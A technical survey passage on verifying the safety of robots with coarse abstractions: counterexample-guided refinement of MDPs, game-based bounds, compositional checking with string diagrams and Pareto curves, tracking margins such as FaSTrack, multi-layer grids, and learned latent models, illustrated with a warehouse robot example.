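Without probabilities, a counterexample to a safety claim is usually a single run that ends in an unsafe state. When the property allows a small probability of collision, one such run is usually not enough to show a violation. Earlier proposals used a collection of runs, a tree-shaped MDP or a Markov chain as the counterexample, but Chadha and Viswanathan show that some violated safety properties have no counterexample of any of these kinds. They therefore define a counterexample as any MDP that violates the property and that the coarse model simulates. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find one that would no longer violate the property if any state or transition were removed.

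The two-cell lane from earlier, where the true collision probability is about 0.021, illustrates the test. Suppose we want to verify that this probability is at most 0.05. With the two cells merged, a coarse policy can make a collision certain, so the checker reports a violation. The counterexample is a single state that leads to a collision with probability 0.02 and back to itself with probability 0.98. To match it, the fine model would need a collision probability of at least 0.02 again on the next step, but by then the robot is in the second cell, where the probability is 0.001. The violation is therefore a false alarm, and splitting the region into its two cells lowers the computed probability to about 0.021.

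The counterexample also records which coarse states it came from. The fine model confirms it only by reproducing the behaviour in those same regions, not by showing a similar danger elsewhere in the building.

### Bounds from a game

When the check fails in this loop, the coarse value doesn't show how far off it is. Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker proposed a two-player game of the kind described earlier, which gives lower and upper bounds. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) notes that these bounds are very loose if the coarse model doesn't separate the system's own choices from the choice of a fine state within the region.

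Suppose a region contains cells u and v, and the robot can turn left or right in either. From u, it collides with probability 0.1 if it turns left and 0.3 if it turns right. From v, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. The lowest achievable risk is 0.1 from u and 0.05 from v, so the game bounds it between 0.05 and 0.1. The highest risk is 0.3 from u and 0.2 from v, so the game bounds it between 0.2 and 0.3. If we merge the choice of cell with the choice of turn, the coarse model has four transitions to choose from, and we know only that both risks lie between 0.05 and 0.3. The game therefore proves that the robot can keep the risk to 0.1 or less, but the merged model doesn't.

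*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* computes these four bounds with four games that have the same moves and differ only in who wins.

Storm starts with a grouping derived from the property, solves the game and stops if the bounds are close enough. Otherwise it splits regions and repeats. It builds the game directly from the program that describes the model, so it doesn't have to list all the fine states and can handle some infinite models. *MeGARA* (2014) applies the method to a continuous-time relative of MDPs and decides where to split by comparing the policies behind the lower and upper bounds. If the bounds differ, these policies must differ in at least one coarse state, and such states are candidates for splitting.

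In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of building a coarse model from the same grouping of states. One averages the fine transition probabilities, one gives each coarse transition an interval that covers them, and one builds a game. The game version performed best. Their method groups states that satisfy or violate the property for the same reasons, but it first has to analyse the whole fine model, which abstraction is supposed to avoid. They see more promise in finding the reasons on a small version of a model and reusing them on a larger one. Their taxi example grows from 93 states on a 3 by 3 grid to about 10 million on a 100 by 100 grid.

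Smaller regions don't always give tighter bounds, as *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) shows for models with random timers. One timer rings at a random moment between 3 and 4, the other between 0 and 4, and the chance that the first rings before the second is 1/8. Suppose the coarse model records only which part of its range the second timer falls in, and assumes the first timer could ring first whenever that part overlaps the first timer's range. With three equal parts, one overlaps, so the upper bound is 1/3. With five, two overlap, and the bound rises to 2/5. The five parts are narrower, but they don't keep the old boundaries. The paper conjectures that refinement never loosens the bound if it only adds boundaries.

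### Analysing some regions more closely than others

In *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, Junges and Spaan (2022) keep the regions fixed and refine the checker's information about each one. Their method applies to systems that repeat similar subtasks, such as inspecting rooms or sending packets.

Each region must have exactly one entry state, though it may have several exits. The macro-MDP replaces the region with that entry state and records the probability of leaving through each exit and the expected reward, such as time or energy, collected inside under the region's best policy. Hauskrecht's boundary-state model also summarises regions in this way, but it can include several policies per region, while the macro-MDP includes only one.

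The simplest algorithm, which Junges and Spaan call enumeration, solves every region and then the macro-MDP. It never holds the whole fine model in memory, but it is slow if there are hundreds of thousands of regions. Their refinement algorithm starts with an interval for each unknown probability and reward. Solving the macro-MDP with the most and least favourable values in those intervals gives upper and lower bounds on the total expected reward before the checker has analysed every region exactly.

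The checker gets the intervals from a template, an MDP whose probabilities depend on parameters. If 500 rooms differ only in how slippery their floors are, one template with a slip probability as its parameter describes them all. In one calculation, a technique called parameter lifting finds bounds on the result that hold for every room whose slip probability is in a given range.

Their example is a program that sends a token three times over an unreliable channel. In each transmission, the token has to get through and then an acknowledgement has to come back. Each attempt at either step takes one unit of time and succeeds with probability p, so a transmission takes 2/p units on average. The channel's quality changes between transmissions, so p ranges from 0.32 to about 0.78.

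A single calculation on the template shows that each transmission takes between 2.56 and 6.25 units on average, so three take between 7.68 and 18.75.

The checker then splits the range of p. For values from 0.32 to 0.4, a transmission takes 5 to 6.25 units, and for values from 0.5 up, it takes 2.56 to 4. With one transmission over a poor channel and two over a better one, the macro-MDP gives a total between 5 + 2 × 2.56 = 10.12 and 6.25 + 2 × 4 = 14.25. The exact total, from analysing every case, is about 12.3.

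How far to refine depends on the requirement. If the average must be at most 20 units, the first calculation proves it. A limit of 15 requires one split, and a limit of 13 requires more than one.

### The refinement loop and its running times

The full algorithm keeps a queue of sets of similar regions. It takes a set from the queue, bounds it using the template and splits it in two if it contains more than one region. If a set contains only one region, the checker solves that region exactly. Every eight rounds, the algorithm solves the macro-MDP again, and it stops when the lower bound is at least a chosen fraction of the upper bound, called the tolerance. In the token example, the lower bound is 0.41 of the upper bound before the split and 0.71 after it, so the algorithm would stop after the split with a tolerance of 50% but not 90%.

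The checker prioritizes sets with wide intervals and regions that the current best policy is likely to visit often. Early versions treated all regions as equally important, which worked badly because regions the policy never enters don't affect the answer. The checker also solves the most frequently visited regions individually instead of waiting for the splits to isolate them. The loop always ends because there are finitely many regions, and the bounds are valid even if someone stops it early.

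Junges and Spaan built a prototype, LEVEL-UP, on top of Storm and ran it on a laptop with a memory limit of 8 GB. The table shows the size of four test models and how many seconds each method took. The percentages are the required ratio of the lower bound to the upper bound.

| Model | Fine states (order of magnitude) | Regions | States per region | Enumeration | Refinement, 50% | Refinement, 90% | Refinement, 95% |
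|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail (12) | 10^9 | 236,802 | 2,801 | 738 | 16 | 43 | 130 |
| corr (11,8,200) | 10^8 | 624 | 240,000 | 689 | 51 | 313 | 568 |
| sdn (5,12,4,4) | 10^8 | 23,375 | 13,506 | 62 | 2 | 20 | 112 |
| netw (30,50) | 10^8 | 9,801 | 4,026 | 23 | 8 | 33 | 46 |

The fine models in the tests had between 10^7 and 10^9 states. A conventional checker reaches its limit at around 10^8 on a machine of this size, so even enumeration without refinement can handle models that are too large for a conventional checker. Refinement was 17 times faster than enumeration on the mail model at the 90% tolerance. On the sdn model it was three times faster at 90% but took nearly twice as long at 95%, because tight bounds require the checker to look at many regions almost individually. On the netw model it was slower than enumeration even at 90%. In the 95% run on that model, about 60% of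 refinement's time went into repeatedly solving the macro-MDP, which refining the regions can't speed up.

A tolerance of 95% is also weaker than it sounds for a safety claim. If the true success probability is 0.99, the lower bound could be as low as 0.94, so the proven limit on the chance of failure would be about 6% when the true chance is 1%.

The prototype supports only regions with one or two exits. Each region must also have a single entry state, which is awkward. If the state includes the forklift's cell, a warehouse room with four doors has up to 4 × 400 = 1,600 entry states, and the model would need a separate copy of the room for each.

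### When the best policy for a region depends on the rest

The macro-MDP contains one policy for each region, which the checker chooses without considering the rest of the system. Junges and Spaan therefore assume that the best policies for the separate regions can be combined into a best policy for the whole. This is guaranteed if each region has a single exit, since the policy then can't affect where the system goes next, or if the regions contain no choices. For Markov chains, which have no choices, *DTMC Model Checking by Path Abstraction Revisited (extended version)* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2025) proves that summarising one set of states after another gives the exact probability of reaching the goal, whichever sets of non-goal states we choose.

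The assumption can also hold for a region with two exits if one exit means that a subtask succeeded, the other means that it failed, and success is always better. But it often doesn't hold when both exits lead onwards. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that we can picture as a robot leaving a room with two doors. The first policy reaches the east door with probability 0.2 and the north door with probability 0.7. The second reaches them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Someone who looks only at the room would prefer the first policy, since it gets the robot out 90% of the time instead of 80%.

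Suppose the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.8 from the east door and 0.3 from the north door. The policy that favours the north door succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the other with probability 0.54. If the probabilities of reaching the goal were instead 0.2 from the east door and 0.7 from the north door, the policy that favours the north door would be better, succeeding with probability 0.53 compared with 0.26. So the better policy for the room depends on the robot's chances of reaching the goal from each door, and can't be chosen by analysing the room alone.

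If we pick the wrong policy when calculating a robot's success probability, the result is inefficient but safe, because the robot can still achieve the reported 0.37. In a safety check, however, we usually want the highest probability of an error over all the choices that other people might make. If the doors led towards an error, a report of 0.37 would understate a risk of 0.54. Rewards don't help here, because if the only reward is for reaching the error, every policy inside an error-free region gets zero reward and looks equally good.

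### Keeping every worthwhile trade-off

Later checkers by Kazuki Watanabe, Ichiro Hasuo, Sebastian Junges and others do not make this assumption. These checkers represent a system as a string diagram, in which the components are MDPs with several entrances and exits, and wires connect the exits of one component to the entrances of another. For the warehouse, the components would be rooms and the wires doorways. Wires can run in both directions, so the robot can return to a room it has left.

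*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart et al., 2023) introduced the approach with an algorithm that computes exact optimal rewards. The algorithm goes through every deterministic policy of every component, which soon becomes impossible. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt et al., 2024) keeps only the policies on each component's Pareto curve. A policy is on this curve if no other policy is at least as likely to reach each exit and more likely to reach at least one. Both policies in the two-door room can be on the curve, because each is better for a different door.

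Computing the whole curve usually takes too long, so the checker encloses it between an inner and an outer approximation. It picks a weight for each exit and finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of exit probabilities. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3, and only the two policies above to choose from, the highest sum is 0.54. This gives one achievable pair, (0.6, 0.2), and shows that no policy can achieve a pair (x, y) with 0.8x + 0.3y above 0.54. Repeating this with other weights adds achievable pairs to the inner approximation and removes unachievable pairs from the outer one.

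The checker then replaces the component with a tiny "shortcut" MDP that has one action for each pair. Each action is in effect an option. Connecting the shortcuts gives a lower bound for the whole system if they are built from achievable pairs, and an upper bound if they are built from the outer approximation.

The error can grow sharply when components form a loop. Suppose that on each visit to a room, the robot returns to the corridor with probability 0.99 and reaches the goal with a probability that we know only to be between 0.001 and 0.009. From the corridor it always enters the room again. Its overall chance of success is then between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 grows to 0.8. Without loops the growth is moderate. In another example from the paper, errors of 0.1 and 0.05 in two connected components lead to a total error of 0.165. An error can also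 disappear from the total if it concerns a room that the best policy doesn't visit.

On a one-way grid of 250 by 250 rooms, with 660 million states, the Pareto method finished in 141 seconds at its finer setting, while the conventional method ran out of memory. The Pareto method's reported error was below 10^−22, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The rooms contain holes, and the error shrinks as the grid grows, probably because the chance of getting through hundreds of rooms is itself close to zero. On a grid of the same size made of dice games, the coarser setting gave an error of 1, so its bounds were uninformative, and the finer setting gave an error of 0.0007.

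The method performs poorly on components with more than three exits. On a 100 by 100 grid of small rooms with two-way doors, it hadn't finished after 15 minutes, while the conventional method took 19 seconds. Rooms in the middle of the warehouse have four doors, so they have too many exits even without tracking the forklift's position.

### Computing only the trade-offs that matter

*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* avoids computing complete curves. If the checker already has the chances of success beyond the two doors, say 0.8 and 0.3, it can use them as weights and solve the room as an ordinary MDP. When doors can be used in both directions, it has to start with estimates and revise them by going round the diagram repeatedly.

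Since many rooms are identical, the checker can reuse earlier results. Suppose it has solved the two-door room for the weights (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7), and now needs it for (0.75, 0.3). One pair of exit probabilities it has already found, (0.6, 0.2), gives a lower bound of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.51. Because the two exit probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the earlier results also imply that the value can't exceed 0.516. If a gap of 0.006 is acceptable, the checker doesn't have to solve the room again.

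The experiments compared several versions, with limits of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The last two columns of the table show top-down versions. One reuses a result only when the weights are exactly the same, and the other also uses the stored curves to decide when to stop. Times are in seconds.

| Model | States | Whole model at once | Curves first | Top-down, exact reuse | Top-down, with curves |
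|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way grid, 250 × 250 large rooms | 6.6 × 10^8 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Timed out | 273 |
| One-way grid, 500 × 500 small rooms | 2.1 × 10^7 | Timed out | Out of memory | 100 | Timed out |
| Two-way grid, 100 × 100 small rooms | 8.5 × 10^5 | 15 | Timed out | 32 | Timed out |
| Chain of 100 large rooms | 1.1 × 10^6 | Timed out | 7 | 57 | 4 |

No version was best in every case. The top-down approach with exact reuse can handle the two-way grid, but checking the whole model at once may be faster if it fits into memory. Reusing approximate results often took more time than it saved, because looking up a stored curve can take as long as solving a small room.

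Watanabe and colleagues prove that if the algorithm stops, its answer is within the requested error, but they can't yet guarantee that it stops. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. That was up to 100 times slower, so most of the experiments used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose rounding can make results unsound. Where the researchers could compute exact solutions, the results differed from them by less than 0.00001. That would be reassuring for most purposes, but proving that a risk is below one in a million would require exact arithmetic.

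*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends string diagrams to requirements that something happen infinitely often with probability 1, such as a robot returning to its charger. Someone must supply the components for all these checkers. Watanabe and colleagues describe finding a good way to divide an existing MDP as an open problem.

### Block summaries in software

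Programs that verify other programs also skip intermediate steps. They explore a tree of abstract states, each recording a few facts about the variables of the program being checked. Traditionally, each step in this tree covered one small block of code. In *Software Model Checking via Large-Block Encoding*, Beyer, Cimatti and colleagues (2009) let each step cover much more code, and this outperformed the traditional method on a set of C programs.

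Suppose a program sets t to x and then y to t − x, and the verifier tracks only whether y is 0. If it abstracts after each line, it discards the fact that t equals x after the first, so it can't determine whether y is 0 after the second. If it treats both lines as one block, one formula contains both assignments, and a solver can deduce that y is 0. The verifier still discards t afterwards, but the solver has already used it. A block can also contain branches. Ten if-statements in a row allow up to 1,024 paths, and one formula covers them all.

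*Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022) describes how the verifier CPAchecker divides a program in this way. It abstracts only at loop heads and error locations, and a block formula encodes every possible path from one such point to the next. A block corresponds to an option, and loop heads correspond to doorways. Ending a block at an error location has the same purpose as stopping an option on collision. Unlike an option's table of end states, a block formula determines only which end states are possible, not their probabilities. This is enough to prove that a program never reaches an error, but not to bound how often it does.

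## Coarse grids and simplified planners for continuous dynamics

The checkers in the previous section need a finite list of states, but a real robot moves continuously, and its fine model is a set of differential equations. The coarse model can be a simpler continuous model that leaves out most of the physics, or a finite grid laid over the state space.

### Planning with a margin

Suppose the simplified robot is a point that can change direction instantly, while the real one has momentum and drifts. Let p(t) be the position of the point at time t and x(t) that of the real robot. If they are never more than d apart, and the plan keeps the point more than d from every obstacle, then for any point o of an obstacle

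|x(t) − o| ≥ |p(t) − o| − |x(t) − p(t)| > d − d = 0,

so the real robot never touches it. (If the robot has a radius, we add that to d.) To show that the robot also arrives, we shrink the goal by d on every side. A plan that ends in the smaller goal puts the real robot inside the original one.

In exact simulation, matching states must have the same labels. Here, matching positions can differ by up to d, so we enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by d. The hard part is proving that the positions never differ by more than d.

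### Approximate simulation functions

One way to prove a margin is to use a simulation function, as Antoine Girard and George Pappas did for hierarchical control in 2009. The function assigns a number V to each pair of states, one from each model, and V is never less than the distance between the two positions. The function is paired with an interface, a rule that turns the simplified robot's movements into commands for the real one. Under this rule, V falls whenever it is above some level c, which depends on how fast the simplified robot can move. If V starts at or below c, it stays there, so c is a valid margin.

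For example, take a cart on a straight track whose motor controls its acceleration. The planner is a point that moves at up to W = 0.5 m/s and can reverse instantly. Let e be the cart's position minus the point's, v the cart's velocity and w the point's. In metres and seconds, the interface sets the acceleration to −e − 2v. If we write s for e + v, the equations of motion become

de/dt = −e + s − w and ds/dt = −s − w.

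Let V be the larger of |e| and 2|s|, and suppose V is above 2W. If 2|s| is larger, |s| is greater than W, so |s| falls whatever the planner does. If |e| is larger, |s| is at most |e|/2 and |w| is less than |e|/2, so |e| falls. A cart that starts at rest on the planned point therefore stays within 2W, or 1 m, of that point. This interface can't guarantee a smaller margin, because a cart following a point that moves steadily at 0.5 m/s ends up 1 m behind.

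A stiffer interface, with an acceleration of −4e − 4v, halves the margin but needs twice the acceleration. If the motor can't produce that much acceleration, the proof no longer applies.

According to *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020), the main weakness of the standard framework is that it ignores disturbances to the real system. The paper proposes a robust version. In the cart example, disturbances that move the cart at up to 0.1 m/s have the same effect on the error as a faster planner, so the margin rises to 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2 m. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, relaxed the relation between the models so that it tolerates larger mismatches.

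### FaSTrack

Finding a simulation function by hand is much harder for a quadrotor than for a cart. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes the margin numerically by treating tracking as a pursuit game. The real robot chases the simplified one, while the simplified robot's motion and the wind are chosen to drive the two apart. A real planner doesn't choose paths to evade the robot, but assuming this worst case gives a margin that holds for every path it might choose.

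The calculation uses only the relative state r, which combines the position error with the real robot's other variables, such as speed and tilt. Let l(r) be the size of the error. The value V(r) is the largest error that will ever occur if the game starts from r and both sides play as well as possible. In discrete form, the program starts with V = l and repeats

V(r) ← max{ l(r), min over robot commands of max over planner moves and wind of V(r′) },

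where r′ is the relative state a moment later. If the values settle, the lowest one is the smallest error that the robot can guarantee forever. The relative states with this value form the tracking error bound, and a robot that starts inside this set can always stay inside it.

All of this happens before the robot moves and doesn't depend on where the obstacles are. During the flight, the program enlarges each obstacle it senses by the margin, and an ordinary path planner finds a route for the simplified robot. The real robot can use any tracking controller while it is well inside the bound. At the edge it must use the controller from the game, which the program reads from a stored table.

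In the 2017 simulation, a quadrotor model with ten state variables followed a point that moved at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, in wind of up to 0.1 m/s. The margin was 0.81 m in each direction. Each round of planning and control took about 25 milliseconds, so the robot could replan whenever it sensed a new obstacle.

The journal version, *FaSTrack* (2021), reports three more simulations.

| Real model | Simplified model | Margin | Largest error in the simulation | Main offline computation |
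|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5 variables | Car, 3 variables | 0.065 | Below 0.065 | 23 hours |
| Quadrotor, 10 variables | Point, 3 variables | 0.9 m | Below 0.9 m | 12 hours |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | Point with momentum, 4 variables | 1.11 m or more | Below 0.45 m | 30 hours |

The difference between the two margins for the ten-variable quadrotor may mean little, because the papers use different tilt limits and the later one describes its error measure in two ways.

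The offline computation needs a grid over the relative state. The car's grid has about 55 million points, and according to the paper, five dimensions is the limit of what the method can handle. The method could be applied to the ten-variable quadrotor only because the quadrotor's equations separate into two four-variable systems and one two-variable system. A single grid over all ten variables, with 50 values for each, would have about 10^17 points.

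In the eight-variable example, the game's values did not converge, so the margin is larger for times further ahead. The planner used small margins early in each plan and larger ones later, replanning every 0.8 seconds. The flight took 13.4 seconds, compared with 14.6 seconds with a constant margin.

### Narrow passages

A margin of d narrows every gap by 2d. With a margin of 0.81 m, the planner can't use a gap of 1.62 m or less, even though it treats the quadrotor as a point. A margin of 1.11 m rules out gaps of up to 2.22 m. But the error in that simulation stayed below 0.45 m, so the quadrotor might well have got through a gap half as wide.

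If no route is left, the planner reports failure, which is safe but doesn't show that the real robot has no route. A goal no wider than 2d disappears, so the planner can also report failure when the real robot might be able to reach the goal.

Slowing the planner can reopen a passage. In the cart example without disturbances, the margin is proportional to the planner's speed, so slowing to 0.1 m/s cuts the margin from 1 m to 0.2 m and the smallest usable gap from 2 m to 0.4 m. A designer could use the fast planner in open areas and the slow one at doorways. The robot would have to let its error shrink to the smaller margin before entering the doorway, because the proof for the slow planner assumes that V starts at or below 0.2.

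The margin also affects how far the robot must be able to sense. According to *FaSTrack* (2021), the sensing range must be at least the margin plus the furthest the planner can move in one planning step, and even that assumes the simplified robot can stop instantly.

### Proved and measured margins

FaSTrack's margin is a proved bound for the robot's equations, under the assumed limits on wind. The journal version also assumes perfect sensing and an exact model of the robot. Because the program computes V numerically, the user has to add a small allowance to the bound, and the guarantee holds only if that allowance covers the numerical error.

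Replacing 1.11 m with something closer to the error seen in simulation, or with a trained network's prediction of the error, would make the margin statistical unless someone proved a bound on the prediction. If 300 independent test flights all stayed within 0.5 m, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar flights would exceed 0.5 m, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This result wouldn't cover a building where the planner makes sharper turns than it did in the tests. It would also be too weak for many safety claims, since it allows almost one failure per hundred flights.

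A learned planner is less of a problem. FaSTrack works with any planner whose output respects the simplified model and the enlarged obstacles, because the game already covers every move that model can make. Even a learned simplified model would be acceptable if its equations were fixed and someone computed the margin between it and the real robot's equations, since the proof depends on how the margin is obtained.

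### Grids with several resolutions

Another way to handle continuous states is to divide the state space into cells and build a finite coarse model. For each cell and command, the program computes the set of states the system could be in after a fixed time step, then adds a transition to every cell that overlaps this set. The resulting model satisfies the feedback refinement relation described earlier, so a controller for the grid also works for the real system at the end of each step. But halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells.

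The time step has to suit the cell width. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s through cells 1 m wide. After a step of 0.25 seconds, it may still be in the same cell, so the coarse model has a transition from that cell back to itself, and the program can't prove that the robot ever leaves. With a step of 1 second, the robot always reaches the next cell, so the model no longer has that transition. But during a longer step, disturbances have more time to push the robot off course, and it can't correct its command until the step ends.

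Large cells also block passages. If a passage is 1.5 m wide and the cells are 1 m wide, every cell across it may overlap a wall, and the program has to treat such cells as unsafe. If the cells were 0.25 m wide, at least five would fit completely between the walls.

*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several layers of grids. Each layer has cells twice as wide and time steps twice as long as the layer below it. To solve a reach-avoid problem, the program works backwards from the target, starting on the coarsest grid. It adds each cell from which some command is certain to lead to a cell it has already solved. When it can't add any more, it moves to a finer grid. After a few steps there, it tries the coarser grid again, because the fine cells may have extended the solved region through a narrow passage into open space.

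Because the layers have different time steps, there is generally no feedback refinement relation between one layer and the next. The proof therefore relates each layer directly to the real system. The program keeps its list of solved states on the finest grid so that every layer can use states solved in the others. The final controller picks the coarsest cell for which it has a command and holds that command for the time step of that cell's layer. Hsu and colleagues prove that this controller works from every state that could be solved using the finest grid alone.

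The method is "lazy" because it computes fine transitions only where the search needs them. An earlier multi-layered version computed all of them in advance. The table compares running times, in seconds, on a problem where a vehicle, described by two position variables and a heading, had to reach a target among obstacles despite disturbances.

| | One fine grid | Three layers, computed in advance | Three layers, lazy |
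|---|---|---|---|
| Computing transitions | 2,590 | 2,628 | 588 |
| Finding the controller | 818 | 73 | 21 |
| Total | 3,408 | 2,701 | 609 |

Using three layers made the search for a controller 11 times faster, but most of the time went into computing transitions, so the total time fell by only a fifth. The lazy version was 5.6 times faster than the single grid. Its advantage depends on open space. When Hsu and colleagues increased the obstacles to 20, the lazy version had to explore the whole fine grid and became slightly slower than the version that computes everything in advance.

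When the robot has no target to reach and only has to stay safe, the search is different. It starts with every safe cell and removes those from which the robot can't stay safe. An older method finished this process on the coarse grid first, so it kept a coarse cell only if the robot could stay safe using coarse cells alone. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that circles a point, with obstacles along the way. Most of each circle is open, but the system needs fine control near the obstacles, so the older method could use very few coarse cells. The new method does one step of the search on each layer in turn. This lets it keep a coarse cell that leads to safe fine cells, and coarse cells end up covering almost the whole area. On this example, it ran twice as fast as the older method.

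### Between sampling instants

These grid controllers guarantee safety only at sampling instants, the moments when one time step ends and the next begins. The finest layer in the vehicle example has a step of 0.225 seconds, so the coarsest has one of 0.9 seconds. During a coarse step, a robot moving at 1 m/s could pass through a shelf 0.5 m thick, even though it starts and ends in safe cells. An option that passes under a press on its way to a safe end state has the same problem.

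Hsu and colleagues note that checking safety only at these instants is common practice. The practice assumes that the time steps and cell sizes leave no "holes" between consecutive cells on a run. They say that extra conditions on how fast the system can change would make this assumption precise, but they don't work out those conditions.

If the robot never moves faster than v, even with disturbances, and the time step is τ, it is always within τ/2 of a sampling instant and therefore within vτ/2 of a position that the program has checked. Enlarging every obstacle by vτ/2 makes the guarantee hold between sampling instants too, by the same argument as for tracking margins. At 1 m/s, this adds 0.45 m for the coarsest layer and 0.11 m for the finest. A passage 1.5 m wide would shrink to 0.6 m on the coarse grid, so the program would have to use fine cells there even if the coarse cells lined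 up with the walls.

An alternative is to compute every position the robot can occupy during the step, not only at the end. This is less pessimistic if the robot usually moves slowly or in a predictable direction, but it takes more computation.

FaSTrack has a related gap. Its proof assumes that the robot switches to the game's controller as soon as it reaches the edge of the bound, but the controller in the 2017 simulation acted only once every 100 milliseconds. Herbert and colleagues point to existing methods for handling this delay but leave it out of their analysis.

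### Why one long step can be tighter than many short ones

When the controller is already fixed, reachability analysis bounds where it can take the system. The analysis starts with a set of possible states and computes, for each step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in. If none of these sets touches an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal, the controller is safe at every sampling instant and reaches the goal.

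Programs usually describe the sets with simple shapes such as boxes, which causes errors that build up. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45° about the origin at each step, starting from a square centred there with sides of 1 m. After one step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides of √2 m. If the program keeps only this box and rotates it, the next box has sides of 2 m. After eight steps the box has sides of 16 m, although every state is back where it started.

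This is called the wrapping effect. The program can avoid it by treating the eight rotations as one calculation and drawing a box only at the end, which gives a square with sides of 1 m. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, call this a symbolic query, as opposed to a concrete query, which covers one step at a time. Large-block encoding in software verification is more precise for the same reason.

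The disadvantage is that a symbolic query needs a separate copy of the system's equations for every step. Sidrane and Tumova study systems controlled by neural networks made of ReLU units, each of which outputs either its input or 0, whichever is larger. Their program turns each query into an optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables recording which of the two each unit outputs, and finds the highest and lowest possible value of each state variable. If one step has m yes-or-no variables, a query covering n steps has nm, and its worst-case solving time grows like 2^(nm). With m = 10, solving eight steps separately involves at most 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 combinations, while one query covering all eight involves up to 2^80, or about 10^24. The solver can usually rule out most combinations early, but queries soon become too slow as steps are added.

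### Choosing the length of each step

An earlier method mixed long and short queries, but users had to choose the lengths by hand. Sidrane and Tumova's algorithm chooses them automatically within an approximate time budget. It first computes the reachable set after one step, then after two, then three, each time in a single query from the starting set. When it estimates that a longer query would leave too little time to finish, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly the longest length it managed. Spending time on the early sets is worthwhile because any error in them carries through to all the later ones.

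The sets are sound no matter how the algorithm divides the steps, though a poor division makes them looser. Each jump also produces a set for every step it covers, so the program can still check for obstacles along the way.

They tested the algorithm on a pendulum, an oscillating cart with a rotating weight, and a car with two different controllers. On the pendulum, it was 21% faster than the hand-tuned method and had less error. On the cart, it was 24% faster with about the same error. With more time, it cut the error on the pendulum by 40%. The table shows the results for the car. The error is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by the total volume of boxes drawn around a million simulated states, so 1 would be ideal.

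| Method | Error, 100-neuron controller | Time (s) | Error, 200-neuron controller | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 | 37.9 | 11.1 |
| Hand-tuned mixture | 4.90 | 400 | 5.29 | 378 |
| TTT | 3.89 | 117 | 4.43 | 131 |

Comparing the boxes by volume overstates the difference for a robot trying to fit through a gap, where width matters more. For the smaller controller, the one-step boxes are 88% too large in total width, and the TTT boxes are 28% too large. The extra 60 percentage points could still easily cause a false alarm at a doorway.

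A larger time budget usually gives tighter sets, but Sidrane and Tumova can't guarantee this. Their algorithm sometimes overruns its budget because it assumes that the time a query takes grows in proportion to the query's length. It also works only with discrete time steps. If the real system moves continuously, the obstacles still need the extra vτ/2 to cover motion between steps.

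## Learned latent models with a measured abstraction error

The methods in the previous sections start from equations or from a complete list of transitions. A team that has only a simulator of the warehouse must learn the coarse model from data and then measure its error. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) does both, and uses the errors measured in separate rooms to bound the error of a prediction about the whole building.

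### A known map with unknown rooms

In the running example, a robot delivers a package in a warehouse among forklifts and workers. The designer draws the map as a graph with a vertex for each room and an edge for each doorway. The transition probabilities inside the rooms are unknown, but the designer can simulate the rooms. For each exit direction, reinforcement learning trains a policy to leave the room that way without entering a bad state. Whenever the robot enters a room, a planner picks the exit and runs the matching policy. CLAPS has the same two levels but requires the dynamics to be known in advance.

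Each policy comes with a latent model, a finite MDP that a neural network has learned. An encoder φ maps every state s of the room to a latent state φ(s), and the model gives the probabilities P̄ of moving between latent states. The policy takes only the latent state as input, so the same policy can run in the latent model and in the real room. The latent models had 8,192 states in one set of experiments and 16,384 in the other, few enough for a model checker to compute the policy's value exactly. That value is the discounted probability of success, so a run that leaves safely after t steps counts as γ^t and a failed run as 0.

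### The transition loss

Suppose the robot takes action a in state s. The simulator can carry out the step and the encoder can then translate the result, or the latent model can take the step directly from φ(s). Each procedure gives a distribution over the next latent state. The transition loss L is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs for a long time:

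L = E[ TV( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ].

If the real step leads to "clear" with probability 0.9 and "forklift ahead" with probability 0.1, and the latent model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the distance for that state and action is 0.1.

Because the loss L is an average, a rare state hardly affects it. If the robot spends 0.1% of its time in a state where the model is completely wrong, that state adds only 0.001 to L. The loss is also specific to one policy, so a policy that visits other states needs a new measurement.

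### From the loss to a gap in value

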